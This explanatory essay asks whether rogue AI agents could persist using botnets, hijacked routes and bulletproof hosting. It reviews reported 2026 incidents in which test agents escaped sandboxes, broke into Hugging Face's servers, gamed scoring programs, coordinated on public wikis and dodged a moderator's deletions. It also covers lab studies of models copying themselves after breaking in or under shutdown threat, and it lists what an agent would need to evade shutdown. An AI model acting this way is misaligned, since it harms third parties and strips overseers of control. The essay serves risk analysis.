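# Could rogue AI agents persist using hijacked routes and bulletproof hosting?

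## What would an AI agent need to keep running after its developer cuts it off?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on computers with little human input. A rogue agent is one that acts against the intentions of its developer and operator. The developer can normally stop such an agent by ending its session or cutting off its access to the model. An agent persists if it keeps running after the people responsible for it have tried to stop it.

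Criminals have spent decades trying to keep servers online against the wishes of police and network operators. They infect other people's machines, steal internet addresses and rent from hosting companies that ignore complaints. Whether a rogue agent could last the same way depends on how well these methods have worked for criminals and on what an agent needs that ordinary malware does not.

Until recently, this question was mostly a matter for safety researchers and company policy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that earlier versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the two companies' rules for handling dangerous capabilities, tracked autonomous replication. As recently as February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described persistence as demonstrated only in certain laboratory settings.

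The question entered the news that summer, after OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and disclosed that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by agents under test. By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that AI could take over the internet with a botnet within a year. In October the company published experiments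 on self-replicating models, which were covered in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

Some specialists object to the word "rogue". In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, said the agents had done what their training taught them to do and that the test environments had very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face break-in an example of negligence. They may well be right about where the blame lies, but that makes little difference to persistence. An agent that keeps working on an assigned task after its developer has withdrawn permission still has to be found and stopped, just like an agent with aims of its own.

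*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause harm, from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that differ from what people intended. An agent that a criminal sends out to spread and steal is following its operator's orders, so it is not a rogue agent in the sense used here. It may need the same machines and addresses as a rogue agent, but the police have somebody to arrest.

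### The parts of an agent and where they run

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that gives the model access to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model is a large neural network, and it needs its weights, a file of learned numbers, to run. In *AI as Cyberattacker*, Schneier (2025) describes agents as models that run in loops, taking actions and chaining tasks together with only occasional human input.

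On each turn of the loop, the program sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model proposes the next action, such as opening a file or visiting a web page. The program uses a tool to carry out the action, adds the result to the record and starts the next turn. Without the model, the loop stops immediately because the program can't choose the next action itself.

These parts can run on different machines. The program may run on a laptop while the model runs in a data centre on another continent and the tools act on a server in a third place. Almost any computer can run the program, and the tools are mostly everyday software, but the model needs much more memory. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a computer must hold them in fast memory to produce answers at a useful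 speed. The most capable models are much larger.

### Company-hosted and self-run agents

Most of what a developer can do about a rogue agent depends on where the model runs.

A company-hosted agent sends each request to a model on the servers of a firm such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the weights stay on those servers. If the firm closes the account, revokes the access key or takes the model offline, the program has no model to query, wherever it is running. Copying the program to other machines would not help, because every copy would depend on the same firm. Anthropic has used this power against people who misuse its models. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had blocked each of the malicious activities it identified. However, a company has to notice an agent before it can cut the agent off.

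A company can cut off access only to its own service. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for other people's exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. Such an agent falls between the company-hosted and the self-run agent. The owner of each exposed model can cut off its access, but there are many owners, and each must first discover the hijacking.

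A self-run agent runs from weights on machines the developer does not control, so the developer has no account to close. In an ABC News report, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described how an agent might contact a cloud computing provider and find a way to run on outside hardware. "So now there's no one to turn you off," he said. This slightly overstates the problem, because the provider could still switch off the machine. But the provider would have to know what was running there, and the developer could no longer shut the agent down without the provider's help.

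An agent cut off by its developer would need a copy of its model's weights, and how hard that is to get depends on the model. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so the agent would not have to steal them. With a closed model, it would have to copy the weights out of the developer's systems or recreate them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* counts this as an additional barrier, along with the specialised and much larger hardware that the most capable models may require. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. To set up a working copy of itself on another machine, the agent would also need its application code and its runtime environment, which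 is the supporting software the code needs to start. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as reproducing all three.

Once copies of an agent exist in several places, responsibility for them is divided among different parties. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats replication as a concern because an agent that spreads beyond its developer's infrastructure becomes harder to control. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and holds that no party could enforce a shutdown across a whole population of such copies. This claim is about authority over the whole population, since many parties could each shut down part of it.

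### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

News reports have used "rogue AI" for several different things. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, names four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system by technical means or trickery, as human hackers have long done. Breaking out is leaving the environment in which the developer meant to keep the agent. Sourbut says both have already happened, and uses the attack on Hugging Face as the running example. He calls full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

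An agent can break out of its test environment and into another company's servers while its developer still controls the model and pays to run it. In the July incident, the agents that attacked Hugging Face lasted only as long as their runs at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of these runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they identified. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped significantly, partly because those runs had ended and partly because the attack had yielded little of use to the agents.

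Full escape, on an ordinary reading, means a self-run agent, and the comparison with criminal hosting applies to that case. Insider infiltration, as the name implies, concerns agents within an organisation, so stolen IP addresses and bulletproof hosting have little relevance to it.

### What a self-run agent would need

An agent that ran from its own copy of the weights would no longer depend on its developer, but it would still need compute, a reachable address, money, and replacements for whatever it lost. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), in its definition of a power-seeking agent, lists compute, labour, finance, energy and physical infrastructure as resources that such an agent might accumulate. An agent would need less than this just to keep running, because whoever owns the machine it runs on already supplies the electricity and the building.

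An AI agent needs compute, the processors and memory that run its model, for as long as it operates. The model's weights are only a file on a disk until a machine loads them. Sceptics argue mainly that models are too large to move around efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power. According to Geo News, Anthropic countered in its October research that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already perform many of the separate tasks in self-replication, though they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic also said these models might assemble computing power from cheap internet-connected devices. Criminals get compute by building botnets, which are groups of infected machines that they control without the owners' consent. A language model needs far more computing power from each machine than most criminal uses of a botnet, which need very little.

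A machine on the internet also needs an address, so that replies can reach it and copies of an agent can find one another. Networks hold addresses in contiguous ranges, called address blocks, and use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks they can reach. Anyone trying to stop an agent can use its address to find the network that carries its traffic, and that network can disconnect the machine. Criminals sometimes get around this with a route hijack, a false BGP announcement that draws traffic for someone else's address block. A hijack supplies only an address, so the machine still needs a physical location and a network to connect it.

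Bulletproof hosting supplies both the machine and the address. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, its American counterpart CISA and other agencies, defines a bulletproof host as an infrastructure provider that "knowingly and intentionally" markets and leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals. Such hosts stay in business by ignoring or resisting abuse complaints and legal requests. According to the guidance, they increasingly resell infrastructure stolen or leased from legitimate data centres, internet providers and cloud companies, which may not know who is using it. A host that ignores every complaint may therefore depend on a supplier that would act on them.

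An agent that rents computing power needs money and a payment rail, which is a system for moving money, such as cards, bank transfers or cryptocurrency. Criminals favour cryptocurrency and accounts in other people's names because investigators find such payments hard to trace to a person. Respectable cloud companies tend to ask who the customer is, and as of February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed passing identity checks among the steps that models could not reliably complete. An agent can avoid the need for money by stealing computing power. Aguirre allowed for this when he said that either the agent pays for its service or the people who are paying do not know it is there. The agent would then have to stay unnoticed, often on weaker hardware than a data centre offers.

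An agent would have to keep replacing everything on this list, because owners clean their machines or switch them off, networks withdraw false routes, hosts go out of business and payment companies freeze accounts. Criminal groups cope by infecting new machines and keeping spare command servers, the machines that send a botnet its instructions. An agent would have to copy itself onto new machines, and its population would grow only if it made copies faster than defenders removed them. If defenders removed ten copies a day and the agent made eight, the population would eventually die out, however large it was at the start.

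Defenders can do better than removing copies one at a time if the copies share something, such as a command server, a host or a payment account. Takedowns, which are coordinated actions to disable a criminal network, have usually targeted these shared points. Anthropic warned that a self-replicating model would be hard to stop, assuming there would be "no centralized point to shut off". Whether that would be true of a given agent depends on how it met each of the needs above. For example, a thousand copies with no central server would still have a central point if they all ran at one bulletproof host.

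### Degrees of persistence

Saying that an agent "could persist" means little without specifying for how long and against whom. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) measures persistence by how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once an event has begun. It plots this separately from severity, which is how many people an event affects and how badly. The mildest category covers events that are relatively easy to contain, the next covers events that are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost, and the last is reserved for permanent catastrophes such as human extinction. Separating the two scales is useful here because an agent that only mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines might be very hard to remove and still do modest damage.

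What a rogue agent needs depends on how long it must survive. Surviving for hours takes no special ability, because finding the machine, working out who controls it and reaching someone who can turn it off can take a day. Surviving for weeks while people are trying to stop it is harder, since the agent must either replace the machines it loses or use a host that ignores complaints. Surviving indefinitely against active opposition would require the agent to replace machines as fast as it lost them, while police, network operators and software makers learned how it worked and adapted their defences.

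Under the definition used here, persistence is measured from when someone tries to stop the agent. A forgotten copy could run for months unopposed; *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has decommissioned. Such a copy would have shown that it could go unnoticed, but not that it could survive an attempt to remove it. Similarly, in the July incident, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July, its own detection of suspicious activity to 19 July and its first containment measures to 20 July. The gap of about a week reflects how slowly the company noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how long the agents could have withstood an attempt to remove them.

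## What have AI agents done after leaving their test environments?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents acting outside their developer's control. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published an investigation by Wijk and colleagues, carried out at OpenAI's offices. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. They relied heavily on AI agents to sift this material and warn that some errors probably remain. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact what they wrote.

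The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in software. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it kept the agents in isolated environments that were supposed to have no route to the internet. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

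### How the attack unfolded

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy agent traffic then brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that researchers wiped the board without knowing it existed. According to OpenAI, however, some of its responders had seen the board a week earlier, but the leaders of its incident response had not understood what it meant.

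Testing resumed on 7 July. Within a day, new agents had reached the internet and started a new board, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 of them had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Roughly 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained full control of at least one machine, and copied private data and source code. Wijk and colleagues found that most of these agents were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

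The agents also used other companies' services. They broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud computing company, and relayed traffic through it. Modal said its own platform was not breached. From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored files in a stranger's account at a company that OpenAI identifies only as Organization 1, using a password they had found online.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. On 19 July, an alert about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems finally exposed the agents. Staff began stopping the test runs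 about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

### What the agents ran on

The agents' models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, at OpenAI's expense. Every agent in OpenAI's report belonged to a training or test run that the company had started and could end. What the agents took from other people helped the attack, but they still depended on OpenAI to keep running.

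The nearest thing to a botnet was a small remote-control program that an agent installed on Hugging Face's servers. Much like ordinary botnet software, it kept fetching new commands and sending back results. But it contained no AI model, so it could only carry out commands that agents at OpenAI had written, and would have had no new commands to run if those agents stopped.

OpenAI describes stolen credentials, datasets and source code, but no copying of model weights. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that no copying took place. Wijk and colleagues list twelve searches they ran on the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans and evading security checks, but none was for attempts to copy weights or start a model elsewhere. Their investigation also did not cover anything after 13 July. On 19 July agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in OpenAI's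 cloud systems, and the company does not say whether any of these would have given access to where it stores model weights.

The agents needed internet addresses other than OpenAI's because Hugging Face had rejected some of them as bots when it saw their traffic coming from an OpenAI server. They got around this by relaying their traffic through the Modal customer's application, but they could use its address only until the customer or Modal blocked them. On 13 July Hugging Face contacted Modal to have the agents locked out, and that route closed too.

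Neither investigation describes an agent earning or spending money. The agents used OpenAI's computing power and other people's accounts for free, so they had little need for money. Some tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI says it has not seen any succeed.

### Why the attack faded

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. The investigators think some outside process killed the runs, because agents that had started at different times stopped together, but they do not know what it was. It can't have been a response to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know about that attack. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless treat these terminations as a main reason the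 attack wound down.

Losing the coordinators slowed the attack, but the remaining agents kept it going for another day, until Hugging Face revoked their access. According to OpenAI's timeline, they collected more credentials on the afternoon of 12 July and downloaded Hugging Face's source code just after midnight. By 13 July another agent was coordinating work on the board. After Hugging Face revoked access, several agents found that their keys no longer worked. One decided to wait, apparently taking the lockout for a temporary fault, and another posted that its key was dead. OpenAI dates the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face to that day.

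The agents' recovery a week earlier seems to be evidence for the opposite. Axios reports that they found a new way to communicate within two days of losing the first board, then coordinated more aggressively than before. Cutting communications is a weak way to stop a group of agents if it can recover that fast.

The dates in the two investigations make the recovery look quicker but less alarming. OpenAI brought the replacement server online early on 6 July, and the first message on a new board appeared on the afternoon of 8 July. But the runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started only at about 21:00 on 7 July, so the agents took less than a day to set up a new board. They were also new agents. OpenAI had paused some tests, fixed the flaw it knew about and then launched tens of thousands of new runs with access to a similar server. The agent that founded the main board did not know there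 had been an earlier one. OpenAI notes that its research model had been trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels. So the habit survived in the model's weights and reappeared because OpenAI ran the model again.

Agents' notes, programs and access keys also lasted beyond their runs. The agent that founded the main board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Some agents set up small programs to report on the scoring process after their own runs had ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server. They used these to regain administrator access six days after the earlier agents had first obtained it that way, without any agent having to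 stay running in between. When OpenAI cleaned up, it removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages.

Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work using this family of research models had stopped, and it locked down the weights. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model behind most of the attack. It then found one more version from the same family, little used but still running, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI reports no attempt by the agents to prevent the shutdown. The company was searching its own systems, and a developer that has to search other people's machines should expect to take longer.

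### Message boards on public wikis

OpenAI's agents had also been exchanging messages on public websites. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how four researchers searched the internet for AI agents after the Hugging Face attack and found thousands of messages on old wikis, which are websites that visitors can edit. The agents had ordinary research tasks with a time limit, and were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it. They discovered that they could edit some wikis and used them to leave one another answers.

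Most of the activity was on DSEWiki, a dormant German site for software developers. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits there. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 different names over six weeks.

Unlike in the Hugging Face case, a moderator spent weeks trying to clean up after these agents while they were still active. The moderator began deleting their posts on 2 June. Two weeks later the number of edits rose sharply, to about 13,000 in a week. On 19 June agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began saving backup copies under names starting with "ZZZ". The moderator was losing when the activity dropped to zero on 22 June.

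Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, adds that visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses had viewed the wiki just before the activity stopped. If they are right, OpenAI stopped the agents in a day or so, after the site's moderator had tried for nearly three weeks. The moderator could delete messages but could not shut down the agents, which were running elsewhere. A brief burst of edits on a different topic followed on 1 and 2 July, and it is not clear whether these came from new runs or from runs OpenAI had missed.

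The wiki gave the agents free storage that outlasted their individual runs, but no computing power or money. Willison infers from their messages that all their web traffic passed through a gateway at OpenAI, which is consistent with the agents never having left the company's machines. The evidence is incomplete, though. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, the moderator had already deleted much of the agents' activity, and the researchers released only a redacted version of their findings because the server logs contained people's IP addresses.

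OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as message boards. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) quotes no date for when the company found out, and Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's statement left this out. Without that date, outsiders cannot work out how long the agents ran after the company first knew about them, which would be a better measure of persistence than the six weeks of edits. There may be more cases, since within days of the confirmation Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a further 12 websites.

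### The Medicare breach and Anthropic's incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Access to the portal would not by itself have given the agent anywhere to run its model, so the breach is not evidence of persistence.

In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models did not have to break out of their test environment, because it was already connected to the internet. Anthropic found these cases when it reviewed past test runs. We can learn little about persistence from them, because nobody was trying to stop the agents while they were active.

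### Whether these agents were "rogue"

OpenAI's own report gives considerable support to Vishal Misra's objection to the word, that the agents did what their training had taught them. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems that were off limits, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. In one task, an agent broke into the place where the reference answer was stored, copied the answer and received full credit. Misra told ABC News that the agents communicated because they had been rewarded for doing so, and OpenAI likewise attributes the habit to training in which working with other agents led to rewards.

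Evidence also supports the charge that OpenAI was negligent, made by Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on the company's Frontier Risk Council. OpenAI had several warnings before the attack but kept testing. It found afterwards that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when it used the instructions and software from its commercial products.

But the agents' instructions told them to use only one specified flaw in each target program, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that took the attack on Hugging Face to be part of its task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. Another withdrew because it judged the activity malicious, but very few agents withdrew. Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders can't check its wording. On the available evidence, the agents pursued an assigned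 goal by means they had been told not to use, which makes them rogue agents in the sense used here, regardless of who is to blame.

The agents' motive affects what the incident can show about persistence. They wanted a passing score and did not seem to value staying in operation much. Several volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the other agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often tried to get past automated security checks but rarely considered hiding from people. An agent trying to survive might have used its week of unnoticed access differently, for instance to look for somewhere else to run.

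An agent could move to rented hardware without having survival as a goal. Anthony Aguirre's example of such a move starts with a system that bends the rules to finish its task, and several of the ExploitGym agents were already short of time and computing budget. Once an agent was running elsewhere, stopping it would take the same work whatever its reasons for moving. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July without knowing what their goals were or whose they were.

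## How well can AI agents copy themselves and run servers?

The July attack is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's agents could have set up their model on someone else's machine, because they never had to. Researchers have tested this ability in laboratories for several years. Early tests split the job into small tasks. Later tests required an agent to do the whole job, at first on a machine it was allowed to use and, by 2026, on machines it had to break into.

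### Separate tasks in RepliBench

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides self-replication into four stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining compute, setting up a copy on that compute, and keeping access to it. Its 20 groups of tasks are simplified versions of what a real agent would have to do, such as buying computing time from a cloud company or passing the identity checks financial companies run on new customers.

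According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time. Failed tries may not matter if nobody is watching, but a failed identity check can get an account closed.

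The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives more recent figures. On 11 of the tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models were best at obtaining compute and money, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. The figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they leave out the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

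The trends report gives no separate score for identity checks, so a good average score for obtaining compute and money could hide failures on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published two months later, still listed these checks among the steps that models could not reliably complete. An agent usually has to pass them to rent computing power from a respectable company, though it can avoid them by stealing computing power instead.

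RepliBench also scores each task separately, whereas a real agent would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. The AI Security Institute concluded that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

### Copying onto a machine that is ready and waiting

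Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tested self-replication from start to finish. In December 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reported that an open-weight model from Meta had copied itself in five of ten trials, and one from Alibaba in nine of ten.

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported a larger test in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They gave 32 models ten trials each, and 11 models copied themselves at least once. The two best, from Mistral and Alibaba, succeeded in 70% of their trials. An Alibaba model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a decent personal computer, succeeded in 30%. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to do better, and none below a certain score succeeded.

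Pan and colleagues gave the agent only one instruction, to replicate onto a new machine. The agent had to work out which files it consisted of, move them, install missing software and start the copy. A trial counted as a success if the copy ran independently and answered a greeting. In earlier tests by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR, agents had installed a smaller model instead of their own. Pan and colleagues used open-weight models so that the copies would not depend on a company's server.

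The agent started with most of what a rogue agent would have to find, and it didn't have to break into anything or pay any bills. It received an access key and the address where the key worked. Its weights were in a labelled folder, next to scripts for starting the model. The "new machine" was a separate compartment on the same physical server, already fitted with a powerful graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models.

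Nobody tried to stop the copies either. Smaller models had 40 minutes and larger ones had two hours, which Pan and colleagues compare to the time before a human supervisor notices an escape. They deleted both the original and the copy at the end of each trial. They also report successes in harder tests. In one, an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. In another, the target machine lacked the necessary software and disk space. These results are relevant to whether a model would try to escape, but the researchers owned the machines and could delete everything on them.

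### Replacing copies as they disappear

The Shanghai AI Laboratory came closer to testing persistence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an experiment in which an agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines under common management software. The agent was told to keep the service running even though the cluster might shut down some of the agent's copies to save resources. An automatic process kept removing these copies. Starting more copies of the same service helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate service that the process did not target.

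Most of the 21 model variants noticed the problem and started extra copies, but 14 of them never escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of its runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 40%. Models that failed usually kept adding copies to the service that was being cut. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ran more than three copies in 80% of its runs but escaped in only 20%. Copying that much would be a poor way to survive on a real cluster, because whoever pays for the machines would probably notice.

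Even the successful agents faced weak opposition, because the process followed a fixed rule and ignored the new service. A human administrator who found the service could delete it and revoke the agent's permission to start others. The agents had that permission from the beginning. Agents using closed models like Claude also copied only the service around the model, so every copy still depended on the developer.

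The report is from February 2026, but the models in this experiment date from May 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might well do better. In an earlier experiment, the laboratory found that a threat of shutdown could lead some models to start copying themselves again despite instructions not to.

### Breaking in and copying across several machines

Agents in these tests had permission to use the machines they copied themselves to. In May 2026, the research group Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which reports the first published experiment in which an agent had to break into a machine before copying itself there. The researchers told each agent to break into a server running a web application with a deliberate weakness, find login details and set up a working model on the server. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered queries.

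| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
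| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The Qwen models are open-weight models from Alibaba, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. They copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Claude's 81% therefore measures how well a very capable model can set up a weaker one. A closed model that did this outside the laboratory would leave behind a less capable agent, but one that its own developer could not switch off.

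Refusals kept the larger Qwen model's overall rate down to 7%, but they were inconsistent. The model refused 62% of the time at the first machine, never at the second and 78% of the time at the third. Refusals are also weak protection in an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can remove its safety training.

The agents found it harder to copy themselves than to break in. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in every run but produced a working copy in only 6%. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, broke in about as often and produced a working copy in 81%. The improvement came entirely in the later stages, which were also the weak point in RepliBench. Palisade attributes most of the remaining failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for the record of their actions. Both problems look fixable with better software.

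The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the laboratory, the larger Qwen model succeeded 9% of the time at the second machine and 6% at the third. The researchers usually restarted the agent between machines. When agents had to start the next attack themselves, 3 of 48 runs produced a working copy.

Palisade then launched Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented machine, with three target machines on other networks. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The agent broke into the three targets in turn, through a different weakness each time, and each new copy launched the next attack. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

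Palisade's test setup made the task easier for its agents. Each target had one easy weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have, and its login details were stored where real web applications rarely keep them. The agents knew which server to attack, and in the four-machine chain the researchers had set up each machine to lead to the next. Every target also had enough memory and processing power to run the model, which most servers on the internet do not. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding machines that are powerful enough, reachable and open to attack, but it did not test this.

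That bottleneck matters more than the success rates. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy made another each hour, one agent would become more than 16 million in a day, so the supply of suitable machines would limit the spread long before copying time did. An agent that can try repeatedly can still spread if it fails two times out of three, as long as its failures do not alert anyone.

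Palisade contrasts the speed of copying with the time companies take to detect an intrusion, which the security firm Mandiant puts at a median of ten days. The comparison is not quite fair, because Mandiant's figure covers intruders in general, while copying the larger Qwen model means moving about 119 gigabytes and keeping expensive processors busy, which would stand out on most networks. But machines that can run such a model tend to belong to organisations that already work with AI, where, Palisade notes, large model files and busy processors are routine. The traffic that critics expect to look suspicious may therefore be hardest to notice on the machines an agent would most want.

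Palisade's experiment is strong evidence that current models can spread to suitable, poorly protected machines. It leaves open how long the copies would last there, because nobody tried to remove them. The copies also didn't have to pay for a server, since the researchers paid for the machines. Separate research has tested software that pays for its own servers.

### A network without planted weaknesses

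The planted weaknesses are a much weaker reason than they once were to doubt that Palisade's results would carry over to real companies. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberate way in.

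OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. The models ran their own experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its networks before.

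The conditions still favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team matters more for persistence, because a real team might have noticed the intruder in 15 hours, and an agent that has to hide would probably work more slowly or avoid some methods of breaking in.

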